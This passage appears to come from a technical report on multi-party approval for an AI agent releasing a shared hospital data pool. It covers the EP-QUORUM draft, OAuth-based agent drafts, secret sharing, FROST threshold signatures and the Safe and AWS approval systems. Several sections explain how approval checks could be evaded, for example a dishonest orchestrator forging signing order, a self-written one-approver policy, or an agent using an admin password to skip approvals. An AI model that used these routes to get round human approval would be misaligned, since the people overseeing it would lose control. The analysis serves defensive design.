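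The usual solution is to nest one rule inside another. Any one of a hospital's officers can approve for that hospital, and the release needs approval from all the hospitals. Benaloh and Leichter show that "and" and "or", nested as deeply as necessary, can produce every monotone rule, meaning every rule under which an extra approval never removes permission. Thresholds are not strictly necessary, but they keep the formulas short. Without them, "three of five" has to be written as ten groups of three joined by "or".

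Compound rules can contain conditions that exclude few or no combinations of approvals. He and Yu's deployed system has seven evaluators in five classes: two that check policy, two that check the state of dependent systems, and one each for risk, simulation and escalation to a human. A low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two classes. No class has more than two members, so any three approvals meet the second condition. A high-risk change needs four approvals from at least three classes. Of the 35 possible groups of four, the class condition excludes only the one containing both policy evaluators and both state evaluators. The class conditions would exclude more combinations if existing classes had more evaluators.

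### Voting on shared photos

Hu, Ahn and Jorgensen (2013), in *Multiparty Access Control for Online Social Networks*, designed rules for photos and other content that concern several users. Each person connected with a photo writes a policy in advance about who may see it. These people include the owner, whose space the photo is in, the contributor who posted it there, and anyone tagged in it. When somebody asks to see the photo, the system scores each policy 1 for permit or 0 for deny and averages the scores, with weights if desired.

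Under the "owner-overrides" strategy, the owner has weight 1 and everyone else 0, so the owner is in effect a designated authority. In the hospital example, A would count as the owner simply because the pool sits on A's servers. "Full-consensus-permit" requires an average of 1, so everyone must permit.

The definitions of "majority-permit" treat ties differently. The verbal definition permits a request if more people permit it than deny it, and denies it if more people deny it, so it doesn't cover ties. The formula permits a request at an average of 1/2 or above, so a tie passes. The logic-program version requires more than 1/2, so a tie fails. If E left the pool, and A and B permitted the transfer while C and D denied it, the agent could send the copy under the formula but not under the program.

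Hu and colleagues also allow stricter majorities of over two-thirds or over three-quarters. If A has a weight of 2 and B and C each have a weight of 1, the two-thirds rule requires approval from A and at least one of B and C, because A and either partner together have three-quarters of the weight, while B and C together have half.

In their other method, the threshold is the average of people's ratings of how sensitive the photo is, from 0 to 1. Each person also votes to permit access (1) or deny it (0), and the system permits access only if the average vote is greater than the average rating. If everyone rates the photo 0, one vote to permit is enough. If everyone rates it 1, the system denies access even if everyone votes to permit it, because the average vote cannot exceed 1. A person who votes to deny access and gives a high rating makes access less likely in two ways, by lowering the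 average vote and by raising the threshold.

Each of these methods compares one weighted average with one cut-off, so none can express "(A and B) or (C and D)". When a user shares somebody else's photo further, a single fixed nested rule requires both that user and the original group to permit access. That rule can't express the formula either, because it always requires that user's permission, and no single hospital is in both pairs.

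The model also does not represent silence or abstention separately. If a person's policy does not cover the viewer, the system counts it as a denial. This default is safe, but the record cannot show whether the person objected or never considered the case. Because people write their policies in advance, nobody has to approve each specific action. A policy from C that admits "research partners" would count as C's approval for the company, even if C had never heard of it.

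### All-of and any-of

*SARC* applies to agents directly and has two rules for combining principals' authority, the all-of and any-of rules described earlier. All-of is the default, and it requires that no principal has since revoked its authority. A designer who wants any-of must declare it for that class of action, along with a test of who qualifies. In the paper's example, any senior clinician can authorise an emergency exception, so the designer need not list the clinicians by name. If a case seems to call for a combination that nobody declared, the system escalates it. The agents may not negotiate a combination among themselves, because nobody could audit the result.

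If the hospitals' designer forgets to state a rule, the copy needs all five approvals, so the mistake causes a delay rather than a loss of data. The two rules require either one approval or all of them, so they cannot express a majority, four of five, or different weights for different hospitals.

All-of and any-of are the "and" and "or" that Benaloh and Leichter found sufficient to express every monotone rule, including majority and threshold, if they can be nested. *SARC* assigns one of the two to each class of action and does not describe nesting.

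A designer could still write the count as a separate constraint, because constraints in *SARC* can test the system's state as well as the proposed action. But the default would continue to require all five approvals. To make three of five enough, the designer would have to declare any-of, which makes one hospital's authority formally sufficient, and use the constraint to require three approvals. If somebody later removed that constraint, A alone could release the pool.

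## How can a protocol record the rule and prove that it was met?

Suppose the five hospitals decide to require approval from a majority. When the agent asks the service that holds the pool to send the copy, the service has to establish that three hospitals approved this release. It needs a record it can check without relying on the agent, which may have misread an email or been tricked.

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions* (EP-QUORUM; Schrock, 2026) proposes a format for such a record and a test that the record must pass. The format builds on a companion draft, *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), which defines how one person approves one action. Schrock, who works at a company called EMILIA Protocol, is the sole author of both Internet-Drafts. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical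 standards, has endorsed neither. The latest version of EP-QUORUM is revision 04, dated 6 September 2026.

### Fixing the action

The agent first writes the proposed release as a structured text, the action object. For the hospitals it might look like this, with invented values:

```json
{
  "ep_version": "1.0",
  "action_type": "data.release",
  "target": { "system": "pool.example",
              "resource": "snapshot/0412" },
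  "parameters": { "file_hash": "sha256:3b1f...",
                  "recipient": "company.example",
                  "licence_hash": "sha256:c07a..." },
  "initiator": "ep:entity:pool-agent",
  "policy_id": "ep:policy:outside-release@v1",
  "requested_at": "2026-10-05T09:00:00Z"
}
```

Software puts the text into a standard form, so that spacing and field order don't affect the result. It then uses SHA-256 to compute a 256-bit fingerprint of that text, called the action hash. Any change to the object's content changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second object with the same hash. A signature on the hash of a copy without birth dates therefore isn't valid for a copy that includes them.

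The hash protects only what the object contains. If the object only named "the pool", A could add records overnight without changing the hash, and the approvals would then cover a file that nobody had examined. The example therefore includes a hash of the file. It also includes a hash of the licence, because directors who agree on the file may have different terms in mind.

A signature can't prove what the director saw on the screen. Schrock calls this the gravest risk in the protocol, because the director could sign the hash of one release while reading a description of another. The signing software must build its description from the same data it hashes. Above a threshold set by the organisation, the main details must also reach the approver by a route that the operator of the approval service doesn't control. This makes deception harder, but a compromised phone could still display a false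 description.

### Attaching the policy

A separate text, the quorum policy, contains the roster, the rule and the time limit. If all five hospitals must approve, it could read:

```json
{
  "mode": "threshold",
  "required": 5,
  "approvers": [
    { "role": "release_a", "approver": "ep:approver:director_a" },
    { "role": "release_b", "approver": "ep:approver:director_b" },
    { "role": "release_c", "approver": "ep:approver:director_c" },
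    { "role": "release_d", "approver": "ep:approver:director_d" },
    { "role": "release_e", "approver": "ep:approver:director_e" }
  ],
  "distinct_humans": true,
  "window_sec": 259200
}
```

`required` is k, and `approvers` is the roster, with one slot for each eligible pair of role and person. When `distinct_humans` is true, which is the default, nobody can fill two slots. The approval window, `window_sec`, is the longest time allowed between the first approval and any later one. The default of 900 seconds (15 minutes) may suit two treasurers at their desks, but five hospitals will need longer, so the example allows three days.

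In threshold mode, any k eligible people can approve, in any order. In ordered mode, the approvals must follow the order of the roster. With five slots, A to E, and `required` set to 3, A, B and C must approve in that sequence, so approvals from A, B and D would fail. A, B and C therefore each have a veto, while D and E can only add signatures that the rule doesn't need.

Software also hashes the policy, and each approver signs both the policy hash and the action hash. This ties the approval to one version of the rule. Suppose D's director approves because she knows that all five must agree, and the others later change the rule to a majority. Her signature doesn't count under the new version, and the agent has to ask her again.

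### Collecting one signed decision from each hospital

Software that Schrock calls the orchestrator sends each approver a separate document to sign. Each document contains the two hashes, the approver's name, the service that will carry out the action, and the issue and expiry times. It also contains two random numbers, a nonce that is different for each approver and an authorization instance that is the same for all approvers in one attempt but changes with each new attempt.

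Without the authorization instance, an attacker could combine approvals from different attempts. For example, A might approve the release, then turn against it after the attempt lapses. When the agent tries again, the attacker could add A's old signature to new ones from B and C. The service that holds the pool, or another component it trusts, has to issue the instance number, because the orchestrator could reuse an old one if it were allowed to choose.

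The agent may add a reason of up to 280 characters, and every approver must receive the same text. Otherwise a dishonest orchestrator could tell A that a regulator wanted the release and tell D that A had asked for it, and both signatures would still be valid. The signing software must label the reason as an unverified claim, because anyone who manipulates the agent can influence what it writes.

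The approver signs with a key on her own phone or security key, which first requires a fingerprint or PIN. The orchestrator has no copy of the key, so it can't forge her signature. The receipts draft also permits weaker arrangements, including one for older systems in which the operator signs on her behalf, but the record must show this. A refusal also carries a signature, so D can prove that it refused rather than failed to answer.

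The service also needs a directory that lists which key belongs to which approver. Whoever controls it could register their own key under the name of D's director and approve in her place. Schrock therefore requires the organisation to sign the directory with a key it controls, and gives much less credit to a directory that only the approval service's operator has signed. Since the five hospitals are separate organisations, each should probably sign the entries for its own officers, because A could supply every approval if it signed them all.

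### Checking the set

The quorum gate is the test that the collected approvals must pass. It is fail-closed, meaning missing, malformed or doubtful evidence counts as no permission. Every applicable check must succeed.

| Check | A release that fails it |
|---|---|
| The policy is well formed | The policy has no number in `required` |
| Every signature is valid | One director's device signed without asking for a fingerprint or PIN |
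| Every approval covers this action | B signed a version without postcodes, but the file includes them |
| Every approver is on the roster in the stated role | A's finance director signs, but the policy lists only A's director |
| The approvers are different people, and none is the initiator | C's director fills two slots |
| Their keys are different | The directory lists one phone's key under both D and E |
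| There are enough approvals | Only A and B approve, and the rule requires three |
| In ordered mode, the approvals follow the roster and their stated times increase | B's approval comes before A's |
| If the policy requires a chain, each approval links to the one before it | C's link matches a different signature from B |
| All approvals fall within the window | E's document has an issue time four days after A's |

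The signature check covers every approval in the set, including any beyond the required number. If A, B, C and D approve under a majority rule and D's signature is damaged, the set fails even though three valid approvals remain. The orchestrator can then remove D's approval and submit the rest. To prevent the failure, it must check each approval on arrival and keep invalid ones out of the set.

Comparing both names and keys catches one device that appears under two names. It doesn't catch one person with two names and two devices, or three directors who conspire. Schrock acknowledges both limits and forbids developers from calling the system collusion-proof.

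The ban on approving one's own proposal may also miss some self-approvals, because the record lists the agent as the initiator. If the head of research at A told the agent to prepare the release, and she is also the approver listed in A's slot, the gate would accept her approval because her name differs from the agent's.

### Checking again before the release

The orchestrator checks each approval before the agent asks for the transfer. The service that will send the file, called the verifying executor, must still repeat every check in the gate, because the orchestrator may have a bug or an intruder may control it, and the executor can't tell whether the orchestrator checked correctly.

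The second check would be worthless if the executor took the policy from the same package as the approvals. An attacker at A could write a policy with A as the only approver and `required` set to 1, have A's director sign under it, and submit both. The signature would be genuine and the policy hash would match, so every check would pass. The executor therefore has to get the policy from an authenticated source outside the package and reject any package whose policy differs. The same applies to the key directory and the action hash, which the executor should compute from the transfer it is about to make.

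The receipts draft adds checks at this stage. The executor compares the stated destination with its own identity and the authorization instance with the number on record. It uses its own clock to check whether any document has expired, and looks up the policy currently in force. The result is satisfied, refuse or indeterminate. If the policy requires a current directory entry for E and the executor can't reach it, the result is indeterminate and the copy can't go out, even though nothing has shown that E's approval is invalid.

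A "satisfied" result means only that the approvals meet the rule. The executor still decides whether to act, so the hospitals can combine the approval gate with a fixed limit, such as a ban on releasing names.

The check is most effective inside the system that holds the data. Schrock distinguishes this from a checkpoint between the agent and its credentials. Such a checkpoint protects against mistakes and manipulation by the agent, but an operator who controls the code can bypass it. The weakest arrangement only keeps records for an audit. Hospital A runs the servers, so even under the strongest arrangement it can switch off the check or copy the disks, unless the hospitals encrypt the pool under a key that none of them holds alone.

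### Proving that one approval followed another

Sometimes the order matters. Suppose A inspects the file for the group, B approves only after A's inspection, and C relies on both. The hospitals would want evidence that C didn't sign first.

Until revision 04, EP-QUORUM claimed to prove the order of signing by having each approver sign a hash of the previous approver's document. This didn't prove the order, because a document can be hashed before anyone signs it. The orchestrator could write A's document, put its hash into B's, put the hash of B's into C's, and then collect the signatures in reverse, from C, B and finally A. The set still passed when presented in roster order, because every signature was valid, every link matched, and the orchestrator had written issue times that increased from A to C.

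In revision 04, each approver instead signs a hash of the previous approval after its completion, including the signature:

link(S) = SHA-256(D ‖ S)

Here S is the whole signed approval in standard form, D is a fixed label that marks the purpose of the hash, and ‖ joins the two. B's document must contain the link to A's approval, which nobody can compute until A's device has produced the signature, so nobody can finish B's document before A signs. If A signs the same text again and gets a different signature, the link changes and B must sign again.

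The new chain shows that B's approval depends on A's. It doesn't show when either of them signed, or that B read what A had approved. The policy has to require the chain by name, and the executor has to read this requirement from its own copy of the policy. Otherwise an attacker could submit a set of the old kind. Relabeling an old chain doesn't repair it, because the old signatures don't cover the new links.

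Schrock's revision 03, dated 19 July 2026, still had the fault, which formal checking had not revealed. The August receipts draft reported that the ordered chain had no loops or branches in a checked model. A chain that people signed in reverse would also have no loops or branches, so this result doesn't show that people signed in the required order.

There is little outside evidence so far that the repair is sound. Schrock states that no formal proof covers the new chain and that the earlier analysis of two-out-of-two approval doesn't extend to it. Three verification programs, in JavaScript, Python and Go, are supposed to agree on a shared set of test cases. The same team maintains all three in one repository, so they may all reflect the same misunderstanding. An outside program in Rust passed 164 tests of the wider system in July 2026, but before revision 04.

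### The hospital release under the four rules

Suppose A, B and C approve, D signs a refusal, and E doesn't answer. All four records below use threshold mode, the same action hash and a three-day window. Only the roster and the required number differ.

| Rule | `required` | `approvers` | Approvals in the record | Gate result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C | Not satisfied |
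| Majority | 3 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C | Satisfied |
| Threshold, four of five | 4 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C | Not satisfied |
| Designated authority | 1 | A | A | Satisfied |

Each policy has its own hash, so the hospitals can't collect three signatures under "all" and then present them under "majority". In the last record, the orchestrator must leave out the approvals from B and C because B and C aren't on that roster, and including their approvals would make the set fail.

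Every slot names one person, so a committee that acts as the designated authority needs someone, such as its secretary, to sign for it. The record then proves that the secretary signed, but not that the committee voted. Each hospital's internal decision is also left out of the record.

### What the policy cannot express

EP-QUORUM has no majority mode, so the hospitals have to work out that a majority of five is three and enter that number. If someone later adds a sixth hospital to the roster without changing the number, three approvals are still enough, although they are no longer a majority. The draft requires that the roster be able to supply `required` approvals, but doesn't require that number to be a majority. A majority mode would recalculate the number from the roster each time.

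The roster also doesn't record why anyone is on it. D's director may be on it because D owns some of the records, because a contract gives D a right, or because she is good at spotting errors. If she resigns, the hospitals need to know why she was on it to decide who may replace her. The hospitals could use "owner_d" as the role, but the software would treat it as an arbitrary label. A better policy would have one field for the principal each person represents and another for the basis of that principal's claim, such as a clause of the pooling agreement.

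Without a field for the principal, the gate can count a hospital twice once it names a deputy. Suppose E lists both its director and her deputy, which makes six slots, and `required` stays at 5. The gate would then accept signatures from A, B, C and both of E's officers, although D never agreed. Raising `required` to 6 would force the deputy to sign every time. The hospitals need a nested rule, which a single number can't express. The executor could instead require five separate approvals, one from each hospital, and accept either officer for E. But the rule that combines them would then be in the executor's own settings, outside the quorum policy that the approvers sign.

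If A, B and C approve and D refuses, the result is unclear. In the receipts draft, a refusal is final, and a refused authorization can never become approved. Read literally, this gives every member a veto under every rule, if they refuse in time. EP-QUORUM repeats this but also describes a refusal as evidence that the executor can weigh, and none of the gate's checks test for a refusal. If a refusal is only evidence, the approvals from A, B and C are enough, and the executor decides whether D's objection matters.

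The outcome may also depend on the order in which people answer. In the receipts draft's process diagram, a request with enough approvals can only go ahead or expire. A refusal from D on Monday might therefore end the request, while the same refusal on Tuesday, after the third approval, would come too late to stop it.

The hospitals could set a number of refusals that blocks a release, as in He and Yu's system, but they would then have to make sure that refusals reach the executor. A set of approvals can't prove that nobody refused. If the orchestrator leaves out D's refusal, the record shows only an unsigned slot, as it would if D had never answered. The executor would have to receive refusals directly from the hospitals or wait for a signed answer from each of them. If it waits for every answer, E could block the release by not answering.

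### Expiry and reuse

Each approver's document has an expiry time, which the executor checks against its own clock. The approval window limits the time that the whole set of approvals can span. A shorter window leaves an intruder less time to compromise any of the remaining approvers after some have signed.

The window may not limit the time between signatures, because the gate measures it between the issue times written in the documents. If the orchestrator issues all five documents on Monday at 9:00, the span is zero even if E signs a week later. Only the expiry time then limits when E can sign. The hospitals should set both a window and an expiry time, and shouldn't treat the stated issue times as evidence of when anyone signed.

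Once the executor accepts the release, it marks the authorization instance as used and refuses any later request with the same number. This works if the main server and the backup share one store of used numbers. If they keep separate stores, each could accept the same approvals once. Making a payment twice would be harmful, though sending the same file to the same company twice may do little harm.

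A failed attempt shouldn't use up the approvals, because otherwise an attacker could destroy valid approvals by presenting them with the wrong file. Reece (2026) makes this a condition in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, a set of requirements for agents that work across organisations. Interrupted transfers are harder to handle because the executor may not know whether the company has the data, and the approvals alone don't make it safe to resend the data.

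### Withdrawing an approval

Suppose the rule requires unanimous approval, and D approves on Monday. On Tuesday, D learns that the company has a new owner and changes its mind. E, the last to answer, approves on Wednesday. The set of approvals passes because D's signature is still valid and the gate doesn't check whether D still agrees.

D has some ways to stop the release, but they also affect other approvals. It can cancel its director's key in the directory. This works if the policy requires the executor to check for cancelled keys, but it also prevents her from approving anything else with that key. The hospitals can adopt a new version of the policy, but the executor will then reject every approval under the old one, including those from A, B, C and E. The receipts draft also mentions a signed revocation statement as a possible companion document, but the hospitals would need a policy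 that requires the executor to look for one.

Some executors rely on a stored list of withdrawals instead of asking each time. Reece requires the list to be authentic and to have a maximum age, so that an executor with an outdated list can stop. The hospitals should probably require a live check for irreversible actions.

A withdrawal can still arrive at the moment of transfer. The simplest solution would be to record withdrawals in the same store as used authorizations and have the store process one change at a time. If D's withdrawal comes first, the executor finds it and stops. If the executor has already marked the approvals as used, the record shows that D withdrew too late.

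The policy also has to state how a withdrawal affects the count. Suppose A, B, C and D approve a release under a majority rule, and D then withdraws. Three approvals remain, so the release can still go ahead, even though D may have expected its withdrawal to count as a refusal.

### What the OAuth-based drafts offer

Several drafts from 2026 adapt OAuth, the standard for access tokens, to AI agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) mostly combines existing standards. When the authorization server determines that a request needs a person's explicit agreement, it can decline the request or ask the user, for example by phone notification. A click in the agent's own window doesn't authorize the action until the server converts it into a grant. This would stop an agent from inventing its own approvals. But the procedure involves only one user,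 so it has no roster of approvers and no count of approvals. Kasselman and colleagues also note that the phone procedure fits poorly when the need for agreement arises mid-task.

*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) puts more detail into the token, including the text the user saw, what she clicked and when. In its example, a user asks for "something cheap", the agent proposes items under $50, and she confirms that limit. In a dispute, the record shows whether she agreed to the agent's interpretation. However, the authorization server signs this record, not the user's own device, so a reader has to trust the server's account of what she did. If A ran the server for all five hospitals, D would have to trust A's account of D's own approval.

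*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines the same kind of evidence with policies in Rego, a language for writing access rules. Rego could express "any three of these five" and could also handle E's deputy, which EP-QUORUM's single number cannot. However, a rule that counts approvals needs a list of them, and the framework defines a record of one user's consent without defining how to combine several. Its tokens can contain a chain of signatures, but these record how one user's authority passed from agent to agent.

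*OAuth2.0 Extension for Multi-AI Agent Collaboration* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents in which a leading agent obtains tokens for its helpers and the server keeps their combined limits within the group's. All their authority comes from one resource owner. In the hospital example, this would limit what five agents could do for A, but it would not require B's approval.

Reece fits the hospitals' situation more closely because the service that acts and the person who approves may belong to different organisations. Under Reece, an organisation can require a human to decide on the exact action at the time of execution, and no agent further along the chain can remove that requirement. A service that doesn't recognise the requirement must refuse the action. However, one accountable approver is enough to satisfy the requirement.

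Reece also points out that all such schemes assume the agent has no other route to the resource. If the pool's agent also holds an administrator's password, it can copy the data without presenting any approvals.

OAuth and EP-QUORUM can work together. The receipts draft lets an authorization server accept a set of signed approvals as evidence before it issues a token. The hospitals' server could require three valid signatures and then issue a token for this one release. It would have to tie the set to a single grant so that presenting it twice didn't produce two usable tokens. The service that holds the pool could accept the token as usual, but it would be relying on the server's count unless it also received the signatures and ran the gate itself.

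## Should approvers sign separately or share one key?

Under EP-QUORUM, each hospital's director signs with her own key, and the executor counts the signatures. There are two other cryptographic ways to make an action depend on k of n people. The hospitals could split a secret, such as the key to an encrypted file, so that any three of them can rebuild it. Or they could split a signing key and use their pieces to jointly produce one ordinary signature, without anyone ever holding the whole key.

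### Splitting a secret into shares

Padlocks on a cabinet could enforce a k-of-n rule, but the number of locks grows quickly. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. This is because each of the 462 possible groups of five needs a separate lock, with keys held only by the six scientists outside the group. Five hospitals with a majority rule would need ten locks, and each hospital would hold six keys.

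Shamir's scheme uses a curve instead of locks. If any two people should be able to recover the secret, the curve is a straight line. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets the height at one other point. Any two people can combine their points to find the line and therefore the secret, but one person can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

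Suppose A, B and C want to share the number 7. They do all arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11, so 13 becomes 2 and −4 becomes 7. Software picks a random slope, here 3:

q(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

A receives q(1) = 10, B receives q(2) = 2 and C receives q(3) = 5. Any two of them can work back to q(0), which is the secret:

- A and B: 2·q(1) − q(2) = 20 − 2 = 18, which is 7.
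- B and C: 3·q(2) − 2·q(3) = 6 − 10 = −4, which is 7.

From its own share, A knows only that the line has height 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10, and if it were 1, the slope would be 9. Each of the eleven possible secrets matches exactly one slope. Since the software chose the slope at random, all eleven secrets remain equally likely to A, however powerful A's computers are. Real systems use a prime with dozens of digits, so there are too many possible secrets to guess. For larger k, the line is replaced by a polynomial of degree k − 1, so a three-of-five rule uses a parabola.

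Shamir gives the example of a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a card with one share, and a machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The company can also weight the rule by giving the president three shares and each vice-president two, so that the president can sign alone and a vice-president needs one other executive.

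The scheme is vulnerable when the machine has the whole key. Someone who has altered the machine to keep a copy can sign later cheques without any cards. The hospitals would have a similar problem with an encrypted pool. Once three of them rebuild the key to approve one release, whoever holds it can read everything encrypted under it. The hospitals could limit this by encrypting each export under a new key.

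A split decryption key has one advantage over counting signatures. Hospital A can't read an encrypted file without the key, even if it switches off the software that counts approvals. This protection works best for backups and finished exports. The agent has to read the pool for its daily work, so the readable data or a working key would be on A's servers.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

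A threshold signature lets approvers sign jointly without assembling the whole key on one machine. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one such method. It comes from the Internet Research Task Force and is not a standard.

FROST produces a Schnorr signature, a common type. To make one alone, a signer with secret key s picks a fresh random number r and publishes a value that commits her to r without revealing it. She then hashes this commitment together with the public key and the message to get a number c, and computes

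z = r + c·s.

The signature consists of the commitment and z, and anyone with the public key can check it. Because the formula only adds and multiplies, A and B can each apply it to their own share and add the results. In the example above, they would rebuild the key as 2·10 − 2. Suppose A picks the random number 3, B picks 5, and c is 4:

- A computes 3 + 4·(2·10) = 83, which is 6.
- B computes 5 + 4·(−2) = −3, which is 8.
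- The sum is 14, which is 3.

A single signer with the key 7 and the random number 8 (3 + 5) would get 8 + 4·7 = 36, which is also 3. A and B have produced the same signature without either of them computing the key. Their random numbers keep their contributions from revealing their shares. The example leaves out one of FROST's safeguards. Each FROST signer uses two random numbers and combines them in a way that depends on the message and on every signer's commitments, which blocks a forgery attack on earlier schemes. Signers must never reuse these numbers, because reuse can expose the key.

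Signing with FROST takes two rounds. A coordinator chooses at least k shareholders and collects their commitments, then sends them the message and the full list of commitments. Each shareholder returns a partial signature, and the coordinator adds them up. A dishonest coordinator can't forge a signature even with the help of k − 1 shareholders. If the coordinator chooses A, B and C, and C stops responding, the attempt fails even though D was willing to sign, and the coordinator has to start again with A, B and D. The coordinator can check each partial signature to identify who sent an invalid one. FROST doesn't identify who refused to take part, so other software has to detect that.

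The setup also determines whether the full key ever exists in one place. In the simplest arrangement, a trusted dealer creates the key, hands out the shares and is supposed to delete the original. If A were the dealer and kept a copy, A could sign alone for the consortium, and nobody could tell that signature from a joint one. Distributed key generation is the better choice for hospitals that don't fully trust one another, because the shareholders instead create their shares together and the whole key never exists in one place.

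### What each method can prove

| | Separate signatures | Split secret | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does a whole shared key exist? | There is no shared key | Whenever k holders use it | Never, if the holders generated it jointly |
| What does the verifier need? | The rule and every approver's public key | No verifier: the key opens the file | One public key |
| Does the result name the approvers? | Yes | No | No |
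| Can it include signed refusals? | Yes | No | No |

Separate signatures are most useful in a dispute. Suppose the company leaks the data and D's patients sue. If each director signed separately, D can point to its signed refusal, and A, B and C can't easily deny their approvals. A three-of-five FROST signature would look the same whichever three hospitals made it. The coordinator may have kept a log, but D would have little reason to trust that log if A ran the coordinator.

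With separate signatures, the executor can also check roles, such as whether one approval came from a security officer, and the hospitals can change the rule without issuing new keys. Benaloh and Leichter proved that splitting a secret can also handle compound rules. If either of two officers may act for hospital A, both can hold a copy of A's share, but then nobody can tell which of them used it, and changing the rule means distributing new shares. Splitting a secret cannot enforce a rule like "two refusals block the release", because the approvers' shares still work however many others object.

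A joint signature is also weak evidence that anyone reviewed the request, because the shares may be on servers that sign whatever the coordinator sends them. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message so that they don't become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages", but nobody can tell from the signature whether they did. One administrator with access to three servers could produce a valid signature alone, which is why EP-QUORUM does not accept shared custody of a key as human approval. Separate keys can also be kept on servers, but the record would at least show which hospitals' servers signed.

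The joint signature doesn't reveal k either. Three hospitals could rebuild the key and split it again so that any one of them could sign alone. The public key would stay the same, so the company wouldn't notice the change.

A joint signature is most useful when the verifier accepts only one key. Suppose the company's contract software accepts only one signature from "the consortium". With FROST, the hospitals can require three of the five to sign, and the company doesn't have to change anything, because existing software for Ed25519, a widely used signature type, can check the result. The signature is also the same length whether 3 of 5 or 60 of 100 approvers are required. To check separate signatures from a hundred approvers, a verifier would have to keep a hundred public keys up to date.

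The hospitals can also issue new shares when a director leaves, without changing the public key. Shamir does this by choosing a new polynomial that hides the same secret, so old and new shares don't work together. The old shares still work with one another, so under a three-of-five rule, at least three holders must delete theirs to prevent the old set from signing.

The hospitals could use both methods. Each director would sign separately for the internal record, and each hospital's server would add its part of the joint signature only after checking that record. The company would see one signature, and the hospitals would still know who approved. However, they would have to maintain two systems.

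### When approvers need privacy

Suppose D buys most of its drugs from the company and fears worse prices if it refuses the request. If the signatures are public, the company can see that A, B and C approved and D did not. A joint signature hides who approved, which may let D decide on the merits. It may do the same for officials who might face threats for approving something unpopular.

Under unanimity, a joint signature can't hide who signed, because it is valid only if every hospital did. FROST hides the signers only from outsiders. The coordinator chooses them and each signer receives the list of participants, so D's colleagues would know who signed. If the company receives only the file, the executor can check separate signatures and keep them confidential. A joint signature is needed for privacy when the signature will be public, or when whoever checks it shouldn't know who signed.

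Some schemes try to keep approvers both private and accountable. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) contrasts accountable threshold signatures, which identify every signer, with private ones, which reveal neither the signers nor k. It describes TAPS, a design by Boneh and Komlo that combines the two. Outsiders learn nothing about who signed, but the holder of a tracing key can identify the signers. The hospitals could give this key to an outside auditor. If A held it, A could look up who had approved each release, and D would lose much of its protection. Tracing would still identify only those who signed, so the key holder couldn't tell D's refusal from E's silence.

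### A multi-signature wallet

Safe, a digital currency wallet for Ethereum and similar blockchains, uses separate signatures. According to Safe's documentation, the wallet is a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, and has no private key of its own. The contract stores a list of owners and a threshold between 1 and the number of owners. When somebody submits a payment, the contract hashes the payment's details, checks that each signature is valid and comes from a current owner, and makes the payment if there are enough signatures. The signatures must be in order of the owners' addresses, which makes it easy to catch an owner who signs twice.

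The blockchain runs these checks, so no single owner can switch them off. But the owners can enable modules, other programs that can move money without any owner's signature. An agent connected through such a module could bypass the owners. The signatures also can't prove that the owners understood what they signed, as the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit showed.

Owners change the list or the threshold the same way they make a payment, by putting the change in the queue in Safe's app for the other owners to confirm. Under a three-of-five rule, A, B and C could therefore remove D and E and set the threshold to 1. Hospitals that want a majority to approve releases may still want all five to approve changes to the list. Safe applies a single threshold to both, though its guards, programs that check transactions before and after they run, could presumably enforce the stricter rule for list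 changes.

If all five owners must sign and one loses her key, the other four can't make payments or replace her. The Klaytn Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, about its own version of Safe, therefore recommends thresholds such as 2 of 3 or 3 of 5, which let the remaining owners replace a lost account.

### Approval teams at AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers k of n approval for certain sensitive operations, such as opening a protected backup from another account. According to AWS's *Multi-party approval* (2025), an administrator names 3 to 20 approvers and sets a threshold of at least two. The team becomes active only if everyone invited accepts within 24 hours. A plain threshold is the only rule available, so a hospital with two officers on the team could give two of the approvals, as in EP-QUORUM.

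In AWS, a requester must already have permission for an operation before the team is asked to approve it. Approvers then receive an email and can see the requester, the operation, the account and any comment. If the threshold is three, the operation runs automatically after the third approval, as long as the requester still has permission. The request expires after 24 hours, and AWS treats silence as a rejection.

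The administrator who manages the approvers' logins could reset an approver's password and vote in her name. AWS (2026) responded by requiring a six-digit code, sent to the approver's registered email address, for each vote. This helps only if the administrator can't also read that mailbox.

The administrator can't change an active team alone, because the existing team has to approve any change to its members or threshold, according to AWS's *Update an approval team*. Every new approver also has to accept. If any new approver declines, the whole update fails and the old team continues. According to the data company Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval (General availability)* (2026), customers can likewise require a second person's approval for changes to the approval settings. Neither safeguard protects a minority of approvers. On an AWS team that requires three of five approvals, three approvers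 could remove the other two and lower the threshold to two.

Teams can also lose members without anyone noticing. AWS counts approvers as inactive if they have not responded in two or more sessions or can no longer log in. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced test requests that let an administrator find inactive approvers before a real request arrives. While enough active approvers remain, they can vote to replace the inactive ones.

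If too few approvers remain, the team can't approve anything, including replacements for the missing approvers. AWS's *Troubleshooting* tells the customer to open a support ticket with a statement of the business impact and a new list of approvers, which AWS then reviews. This is a sensible solution for one company. But if the five hospitals used an account that A managed, A would write the new list, and AWS's staff would have to judge whether the person listed for E represented E.

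## How often does each rule block a good action or pass a bad one?

An approval rule can block a release that the hospitals should make, or pass one they should refuse. Suppose good requests come from companies that will use the data as they promise, and bad ones from companies that plan to identify patients and sell their names. Each director investigates before she answers, so her approval is evidence that the request is good. The arithmetic below treats approval only as a check, not as consent.

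### Counting the errors

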